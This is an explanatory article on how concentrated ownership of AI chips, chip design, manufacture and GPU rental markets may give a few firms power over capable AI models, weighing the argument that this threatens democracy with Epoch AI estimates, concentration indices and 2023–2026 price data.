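# Concentrated AI compute and the argument that it threatens democratic society

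## What is AI compute, and what does the argument about its concentration claim?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it is in large data centres, on specialised chips that a few companies design and even fewer can manufacture. Since about 2023, legal scholars, campaigners, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have argued, in different ways, that whoever controls it could decide who uses capable AI and how it behaves, and could steer society without being elected. Some of them add that developers should give their models away so that nobody holds this power alone.

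### The basic terms

The word "compute" can mean the number of calculations a task needs, the hardware alone, or the hardware together with its software. Vipra and West (2023) note these three uses in *Computational Power and AI*, a primer for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Engineers count the calculations in floating point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and rate a chip by how many it can do per second.

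Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations at the same time, and AI models require the same. People often use the name for rival AI chips too, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

A language model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers called weights. During training, computers process vast amounts of text, compare the model's prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Inference happens after training, when chips use the finished weights to compute an answer to a user's question. A developer pays most of the cost of training before it has any customers. Inference costs grow with every question and can exceed the cost of training over hundreds of millions of answers.

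The weights are a file, and the developer decides who gets a copy. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on closed models, which outsiders can use only through services the developer permits. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* explains that an open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code secret.

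### From an answer back to the factory

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to explain a ballot measure. OpenAI trained the model, wrote the instructions that shape its tone and refusals, and can close the user's account. But the chips that compute the answer may well be in another company's data centre. When Vipra and West wrote, Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for training and inference; OpenAI has since added others.

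OpenAI trained the model behind the original ChatGPT on GPUs from Nvidia, which designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software through which programmers use its chips. Developers rely on years of code that others have written for CUDA, so switching to a rival such as AMD means rewriting code. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips. In 2023 it was the only firm able to produce the H100, then Nvidia's leading GPU. It also made AMD's high-end chips, so a buyer who switched from Nvidia to AMD still depended on TSMC. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

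A processor must also fetch a model's weights from memory before it can multiply them, so chip makers place very fast memory right beside it. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory. Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than processing speed. By Vipra and West's figures, the H100 could do more than six times as many calculations per second as its predecessor, the A100, but had only 1.65 times the memory bandwidth.

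A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that one of them, or its government, can cut others off. The Dutch government was already using one in 2023, when it required ASML to ask permission before repairing certain machines in China.

People who talk about "controlling AI" tend to blur several positions along this chain. Microsoft owns chips and can rent them out, keep them for itself or let a contract lapse. A developer that rents chips controls its model, in that it holds the weights and sets the model's behaviour, but only while somebody sells it computing time. A law firm that pays for the chatbot controls neither the chips nor the model, though it can switch to another provider. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls one copy but still has to find hardware to run it. Google occupies nearly all of these positions, since it designs AI chips, owns data centres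 and trains models in them. Even a very large owner can run short of chips. Microsoft signed a deal, potentially worth billions, to rent GPUs from CoreWeave, a far smaller cloud company.

### The argument in five premises

Few proponents set the whole argument out in order. As a chain of steps it looks like this:

1. Capable AI models need large amounts of scarce compute.
2. A small number of firms hold that compute.
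3. Holding it gives a firm power over who may use capable models and over how these models behave.
4. A firm can turn that power into influence over beliefs, wealth and public institutions.
5. Markets, law and governments will not restrain this influence in time.

The conclusion that concentrated compute threatens democratic society depends on all five premises. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with about a 33% chance that all five are true. That is very high for a danger of this size, though too low for a settled belief, so the strength of each premise matters.

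The argument depends heavily on how capable a model must be to give someone political power. Vipra and West cite an estimate that the compute behind the largest models had doubled roughly every ten months since 2015, and they say that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably cost more than $100 million overall. But any fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that, with better algorithms, matching the performance of a 2012 model took 44 times less compute than training the original had. The best model can therefore remain too expensive for almost everyone while an older one becomes affordable. Scarce compute is a bottleneck for political power only if that power requires the best model, and an older one may be enough for some purposes, such as writing persuasive messages.

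The premise that few firms hold the compute is the easiest to measure. Its consequences are less obvious, because the firms compete and sometimes deliberately work against one another. Around 2023, Nvidia gave small cloud companies such as CoreWeave preferential access to its H100s at the expense of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all designing or planning their own chips. Firms with such rivalries would find it harder to act together against the public than a single owner would to act alone, though the public might still have very few providers to choose from.

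The step from compute to power over models involves two powers, cutting off access and changing how a model behaves. A cloud company can cut off a developer, but it cannot change the model's behavior without access to the weights. The developer can do both to its users. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point at a US Senate hearing in July 2023, when he argued for caution about open models. According to NDTV, he had in mind that a company with a closed model can monitor its use, revoke access and change what it is allowed to do. Amodei presented these abilities as safety features, which they are, but they also give the company the kind of power that people worried about concentration fear.

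Power over a model becomes political only when its holder uses it for steering, which means shaping, without people's consent, what they believe, choose or are able to do. Amodei also raised this possibility in a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He was describing something a company could attempt, and his warning does not settle the empirical question of whether it would work.

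The premise about restraint is a forecast, and anyone certain that governments will fail would have no reason to propose new laws. Most proponents seem to hold a weaker version, that governments will act too late unless pushed.

### Open distribution as a separate claim

Open distribution means that developers publish the weights of capable models for anyone to run. The claim that they should do so could be false even if all five of the argument's premises are true, although people often present it as the natural conclusion.

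For one thing, a model's weights can't be run without chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to News Anyway. At one byte per weight, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Vipra and West put the price of a server with eight H100s at $300,000 to $400,000 in 2023, so the five servers needed for a single copy would have cost at least $1.5 million. Storing the weights more compactly would reduce that cost but not eliminate it. Anyone who rents the servers instead depends on the cloud companies again.

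Publishing weights is also voluntary, so a developer that releases this year's model can withhold the next one. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them, which matters if the model is dangerous. But open weights might be worth having for research or lower prices even if the fears about democracy prove groundless.

### What is at stake for democracy

Democracy depends partly on citizens having roughly equal influence over public decisions. Great private wealth already strains this equality, and in a January essay Amodei warned of fortunes "well into the trillions" that would give a few people outsize political influence (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Democracy also depends on voters being able to inform themselves before they choose, which becomes harder if a few companies' assistants answer most of their questions and share the same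 slant.

Citizens must also be able to remove those who rule them, but no electorate can dismiss the head of an AI company. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and the public had no vote in either decision. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, ultimately appoints most of the board. This is some check on one person's power, though voters do not choose the trustees either. During a dispute over military uses of AI in March 2026, Altman himself contrasted "a democratically elected government" with "unelected private companies", as quoted in Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He also said that he was terrified of companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

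A society can lose one of these goods and keep the others. A rich industry can gain unequal influence through lobbying, for example, while elections stay free and voters stay well informed. "A threat to democracy" may therefore mean anything from unequal lobbying power to the end of elections, and good evidence for the mild version gives only weak support to the severe one.

### Who has made the argument

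The antimonopoly version of the argument developed in the autumn of 2023. In September, Vipra and West wrote that concentrated compute "expands the economic and political power of the firms that have access". They focused mainly on the market, where cloud companies lock customers in and start-ups cannot avoid contracts with the firms they hope to compete with. A month later, the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) complained in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the debate over AI regulation had largely overlooked market structure, although critical layers of the technology were already highly concentrated.

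In November, the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly, made democracy central to the argument. The summary of its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) urges regulators with limited resources to focus on threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions. It proposes that governments treat cloud computing as a public utility and separate its ownership from the largest platforms. It also credits Europe and the United States with having begun to correct such imbalances through antimonopoly law, which implies that restraint is possible. Its list of immediate actions does not include publishing model weights.

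Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, saw openness as the central issue. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would entrench their own companies, in a thread quoted by Futurism. He worries more about the assistants through which people will get their information than about who owns the chips. In a talk reported in Analytics India Magazine's *‘AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees’*, he said that if a few assistants controlled every citizen's "digital diet", the result would be "extremely dangerous for diversity of thought, for democracy". By January 2026 he was comparing assistants to newspapers, arguing that society needs many of them for the same reason it needs many news outlets, as CFA Institute (2026) reports. The comparison supports variety among assistants, but it supports open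 weights only if closed competitors cannot supply that variety.

Researchers on extreme power concentration worry about a more drastic outcome, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a state. They care less about market shares than about whether such a group would still need the cooperation of officials, soldiers and workers. Amodei raises a similar concern in his January essay, where he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and, after discussing authoritarian governments, names AI companies as the next tier of risk.

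Amodei was milder in a February interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power", said it had come about "almost by accident", and said that elected governments should have a say. Kamath objected that regulation might shut out newcomers. Amodei replied that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue under $500 million a year. LeCun remains unpersuaded, and in November 2026 he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models banned. Amodei denies wanting a ban. Gupta reports in *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power* that in July 2026 Amodei asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

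Altman thinks the danger comes partly from the fear of AI itself. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that people who fear losing control of AI may give up too much liberty for safety, and so help bring about rule by a few. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI had released two open-weight models the year before, but its most powerful ones remain closed, so people would exercise the control he describes largely through services that OpenAI can change or withdraw.

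Each of these executives favours a remedy his own company could accept. LeCun's employer, for example, was publishing open-weight models in 2023. Their statements have some value because they show that the worry has reached the people with the most power to lose, but the executives have a stake in whether the argument's premises are accepted.

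## How concentrated is AI compute?

Most companies don't publish how many AI chips they own. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many chips each designer has sold and who bought them. By its estimate, five American companies known as the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

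### How Epoch counts chips

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's top rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and imprecise kind that works well for AI models, by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google had around 5 million, nearly 4 million of them in its own TPUs.

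Nvidia's chips make up most of the total, so estimating each company's share is mostly a matter of dividing up Nvidia's sales. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI splits this among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each firm's spending on equipment. For example, Epoch estimates that Meta bought about 13% of Nvidia's output in 2025, up from 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom, which Epoch found implausible.

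Epoch estimated CoreWeave's stock at about 850,000 H100-equivalents, including chips awaiting installation. CoreWeave is the cloud company that rents GPUs to Microsoft, and Epoch based the estimate on the electrical capacity of its data centres and the power each chip draws. As a check, Epoch calculated that the installed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

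The 71% figure for the hyperscalers' share is a rough estimate. Epoch AI has also put the share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. In both estimates, the share rose by several percentage points.

H100-equivalents are based on rated speed, which is a fair guide to training capacity, but inference also depends heavily on memory. Epoch has therefore built another index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up 50% of the world's rated speed but about 73% of its inference capacity, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). H100-equivalents therefore understate how many users a company with many Blackwells can serve. The new index is also approximate. When Epoch tested Kimi K3 on a top Blackwell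 chip, the model ran at only about half the predicted rate.

China's 5% share excludes chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Epoch estimates that these amounted to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025, which would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which Epoch assigns to the cloud companies that own them. Counting either group of chips as Chinese would still leave China far below the American total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, looked at where chips ended up rather than who owned them, and found 72% of compute in the United States and about 10% in China.

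A purchased chip may not be running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and the chips may take months to reach a working data centre. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six.

Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership trend because the data weren't final. More recent evidence is indirect. Nvidia said that customers outside the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, which would tend to lower the hyperscalers' 71% share. But the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A dollar has typically bought about 30% more computing power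 each year, so that spending could buy roughly 2.8 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Epoch's Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. So the hyperscalers seem to have kept pace with everyone else, though their spending also covers buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

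### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so Epoch AI separately estimated how much compute five frontier developers (the companies training the most capable models) use for research, training and inference. The table gives the estimates from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). Its last column divides each median by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

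| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

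The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google owns far more compute than OpenAI rents, but about half of it goes to Google's cloud business, and much of the rest runs search, advertising and other products.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute in operation. This fits with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), which concludes that these developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute. That conclusion depends on the installation delay, because the share would be 51% if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the chips that cloud companies use to serve those developers' models to their own customers. Epoch thinks these chips would add roughly a quarter to each of the two totals, which would raise the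 five developers' combined share to about 43% on the shorter delay.

Much of the remaining compute has little to do with chatbots. In mid-2025, Meta was using about half of its chips to choose which posts and adverts people see, according to outside estimates. Other companies run open-weight models, generate images and video, or work on biology.

These figures complicate the argument's second premise, that a few firms hold the compute. The hyperscalers own most of the chips, but OpenAI serves around a billion people with about a tenth of the world's running compute, almost all of it rented. A developer can evidently reach a large part of humanity without owning much hardware or using most of the world's compute. But operating at OpenAI's scale still takes well over a million H100-equivalents, which very few organisations can afford.

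### Further up the supply chain

Chip design is much more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute is probably between 60% and 65%, an estimate based on Epoch's other figures. Owners outside the five hyperscalers hold 29% of all AI compute and about 40% of Nvidia's. If they owned only Nvidia chips, Nvidia would account for 29/40 of the world total, or about 72%, but they also own some Huawei and AMD chips, so its share must be lower. Google's TPUs account for almost 20%, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed nearly all the rest.

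A new chip designer has to persuade customers to leave Nvidia's CUDA software, which is hard even for a large, established company like AMD. Google and Amazon considered offering AMD's AI chips on their clouds but decided against it because too few customers wanted them. AMD has grown recently, but Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, suggests that it isn't taking share from Nvidia in AI systems. Designers also compete for scarce factory time and memory with buyers who commit large sums in advance. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, puts Google's commitments alone at $811 billion.

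TSMC manufactures almost all of these designs. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD rely on it for their AI chips, and together they designed more than 95% of the compute that Epoch counts. A competitor would need tens of billions of dollars and several years to build a factory. It would then have to learn, largely by producing in volume, how to get enough working chips out of a process with hundreds of delicate steps. Customers would also have to adapt their designs to the new factory. TSMC kept its margin above 60% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bug's *Tko na umjetnoj inteligenciji zarađuje, tko plaća, a tko mirno prodaje lopate* (2026), and a manufacturer with close rivals would struggle to do that.

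SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them vertically. One faulty layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of surviving the process, about 78% of stacks will work. A newcomer with slightly lower yields at each layer therefore has far fewer stacks to sell. Chip designers must also test a newcomer's memory at length before they rely on it.

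ASML's most advanced machines still have no competitor. They fire lasers at droplets of molten tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the process takes place in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and its suppliers spent decades developing the technology, and ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up trying to match it.

### Measuring the concentration

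Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000.

For chip ownership, Google's 25% contributes 625 points. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11.5%, which adds 132. The other three hyperscalers share the remaining 34.5 points of the 71%. A split of about 17% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon and 5.5% for Oracle roughly fits Epoch's estimates of what each has bought, and adds 463. CoreWeave, with about 4.3%, and xAI, with about 2.8%, add 26 more. The total is then

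625 + 132 + 463 + 26 ≈ 1,250.

The split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the weakest part of the calculation, but it doesn't change the result much. Any split that keeps Google in first place gives a total between about 1,180 and 1,500. Smaller owners would add only a few points each.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Chip ownership is well below that threshold, but chip design is far above it, at about 4,400 (3,844 + 400 + 9 + 113). This estimate uses shares of 62% for Nvidia, 20% for Google and about 3% for Huawei (China's 5% minus the Nvidia chips included in it), and for simplicity splits the remaining 15% evenly between Amazon and AMD. The index would be even higher for inference capacity, where the Blackwell generation alone would contribute more than 5,300 points.

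| Layer | Who holds it | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | Google 25%, all five hyperscalers 71% | 1,250 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, nearly 100% | over 3,000 |
| Chip design | Nvidia 60–65%, Google about 20% | 4,400 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, more than 95% | over 9,000 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

A court would not accept the first row as it stands, because the world's stock of AI chips isn't a market in the legal sense. A legal market consists of products that buyers could substitute for one another, in an area where they could realistically get them. Authorities often test a proposed market by asking whether a single seller of everything in it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. Much of the chip stock is not for sale or rent. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch described the industry in early 2026, so a start-up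 looking for GPUs could not rent any of Meta's 11.5%. The stock also includes chips bought as far back as 2022, whereas a developer training a new model wants many recent chips in one place.

Cloud computing is closer to a market in the legal sense. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had about 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the research firm Synergy reported in ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). These three alone contribute about 1,290 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. But AI-specific services make up only about a third of this business, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026), and the rest includes ordinary storage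 and web hosting. The market for very large clusters of AI chips has fewer sellers and could easily be more concentrated.

The index is also an imperfect guide to political danger. Economists use it mainly to judge whether firms can raise prices, and a score of 1,250 suggests that a buyer turned away by one owner could probably find another. Someone worried about democracy might care more about how few people would have to agree to cut off a developer or a whole country. Five chief executives control 71% of the compute, and the head of TSMC or ASML could cut off access alone.

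### Where concentration is heading

In a simple projection from its May analysis, Epoch assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, and that they quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the growth rates will certainly change. As the two developers approach using all of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as total production does. AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so speeding up production would be very expensive. Even so, recent data make the early part of the projection believable. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic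 spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A dollar buys more compute each year, so the two developers' compute is probably growing faster than their spending, and both are probably still gaining share.

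Developers are also starting to acquire their own hardware. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch expected it to end up with 10% to 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the AI labs as becoming hyperscalers. This shift would lower the index for chip ownership, because more companies would own large numbers of chips. But a developer with its own chips no longer needs a cloud company's permission to run its models, which removes an outside check on it.

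Rival chips should weaken Nvidia's position. Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres but now sells them to other companies. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts' worth in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts' worth in 2027. For comparison, all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Customers would gain an alternative to Nvidia, but the seller would be the largest owner of AI compute, and TSMC would still make the chips.

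Newer cloud companies are also eroding the incumbents' position, according to Synergy, which names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and several others among the fastest growing. But CoreWeave dominates this group. It has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. Nvidia also invests in these companies, partly to avoid relying on a few powerful customers, so their growth depends to some extent on Nvidia's support.

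Borrowed money also funds AI compute. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that an AI bust like those of the railroad age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroads are a good precedent because, after the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems.

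There are some signs of financial strain. In November, the economist Paul Krugman noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscaler shares had fallen 27% from their peak. CoreWeave is paying 16% interest on long-term debt, and Anthropic has $498 billion of infrastructure commitments that it cannot cancel, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*. The hyperscalers have older businesses to fall back on, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle all now spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in, so some of them might be too short of cash to make acquisitions.

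A bust could also help newcomers by making used chips cheap, much as the telecoms crash of the early 2000s let later companies buy fibre-optic cable at a discount. The bargains would not last as long, because AI chips fall behind within a few years while cable lasts for decades. The large firms would also have an advantage because they already own data centres where they could put the chips.

Such a takeover would raise the ownership index only slightly. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, the increase would be 2 × 17 × 4.3, or about 146 points, which would bring the total to just under 1,400. Regulators would have a much stronger case against the deal if they looked only at companies able to rent out tens of thousands of recent chips in one place, because it would remove one of a handful of such suppliers.

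## How do GPU supply and prices decide who can build and run capable models?

Few organisations that want to build or run a model own AI chips, so most depend on what the owners will sell or rent to them, and on what terms. Renting an H100 GPU cost about $8 an hour at the height of the 2023 shortage and about $2 by October 2024, according to an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of the model-hosting company Featherless, summarised in Willison (2024). By October 2026, rents were rising again and cloud companies were asking small customers to sign multi-year contracts.

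### How organisations get GPUs

Buying GPUs suits a company that can keep them busy around the clock and house them with enough power and cooling. It also takes a lot of cash upfront. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip for workstations and smaller servers, cost about $8,565 when Nvidia launched it in March 2025 and now lists at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express.

Most other organisations rent GPUs. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips, divides the rental market by contract length. Contracts of four or five years go mostly to AI labs, which rent 24,000 to 48,000 of the latest GPUs at once, or more. A cloud company can borrow against such a contract to pay for the chips, so the labs' orders partly determine which data centres get built. Start-ups and smaller labs usually sign for one to three years.

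For short-term use, a customer can rent GPUs on demand, paying a posted hourly price and stopping at any time. Spot rental is usually cheaper, but the owner can take the chips back when someone else wants them. Much of this short-term capacity is left over from longer contracts, so it tends to sell out first in a shortage. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for Blackwell chips on spot terms.

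### Why supply responds slowly

GPU production could not double within the year if demand doubled this month, because TSMC's most advanced production lines are already full and a new factory takes years. Memory is also scarce. By early 2026, contract prices for two kinds of ordinary memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers responded by raising prices far more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies then delayed or dropped planned data centres. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

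Finished chips also need a building and a power supply. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Bank of America analysts expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2029.

These delays help explain why the market has swung from shortage to glut and back. Companies that ordered chips during the 2023 shortage received many of them after demand had cooled. Cheah attributed the 2024 glut to companies reselling computing time they had reserved, fewer new firms training models from scratch, and many developers finding it cheaper to adapt open models. Demand then rose sharply again with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and call on a model many times for each one. The text passing through OpenAI's service for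 software developers grew from 6 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March.

### What an H100 costs to rent

SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100, which give rather different results. One comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and customers about the price of a one-year contract. The other, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is an average of rental prices across the whole market, weighted toward the largest clouds.

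| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

News reports usually quote $1.70 for October 2025 and $2.35 for March 2026, which are the midpoints of the one-year ranges. That is a rise of 38% in five months, during which the composite index fell slightly. The index probably missed the shortage because cloud companies seldom change their posted on-demand prices, even when demand rises and they run out of chips.

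The table also shows that the 2023 shortage hit short-term renters hardest. A company that could commit to a year paid around $3 an hour while others paid more than twice as much.

By October 2026, the one-year rental price of an H100 had risen 60% in a year to about $2.70 an hour, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. An index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies showed a similar price of $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53. Amazon was charging $5.97 for H100 time reserved in advance, up from $5.19 in August, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* The same chip could therefore cost more than twice as much depending on the seller and the contract. Chips normally lose value as better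 ones arrive, but the H100, on sale since 2022, was still renting for about 90% of its early 2023 contract price.

The most dramatic figures of the autumn came from Ornn, a start-up that brokers short-term GPU rentals and publishes price data. Using these figures, Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that every GPU model in the data cost more to rent than in January. He also compared each price with what it would have been if the chip had lost value evenly over six years, and found prices 9% to 143% higher. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) misreported the 143% as the rise in H200 rents since January. Asianet Newsable kept the two comparisons separate, as Sternstein did, and put the rise since January at 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100.

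Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in these numbers. Its crypto fund led Ornn's $33 million seed round in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, and the firm has stakes in many AI companies. But the SemiAnalysis survey also shows a large rise, so the upward direction isn't in doubt. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division has long published oil and gas prices, started daily GPU price assessments in December and may become a more independent source.

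In November there were signs that supply was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden overhang of supply. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* cites a SemiAnalysis report that contract prices for two of the newest Blackwell products had fallen 10% in the month. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, replied that prices were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising considerably for large, well-connected clusters. His claim is weak evidence because he is a seller, but the two kinds of supply do serve different needs. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while many smaller jobs run well on scattered machines. If he is right, running models was getting cheaper while training the largest ones was getting more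 expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents were still edging up at the end of the month.

### Rationing without prices

In a shortage, a cloud company can raise its price until enough customers drop out, or keep its price and choose which customers to serve, as the large clouds often did in 2026. Exame (2026) reported in April that Microsoft and Amazon were directing their Nvidia GPUs to internal teams and large corporate customers. They had done much the same in 2023, when they gave priority to strategic customers such as OpenAI. Anthropic's growth had since put more pressure on supply.

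Microsoft gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spent the most on its cloud. A customer who wanted Blackwell chips had to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, and Microsoft could take them back if they sat idle for a few hours. CoreWeave began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. Many providers also wanted up to 30% of the payment in advance, and sometimes a guarantor.

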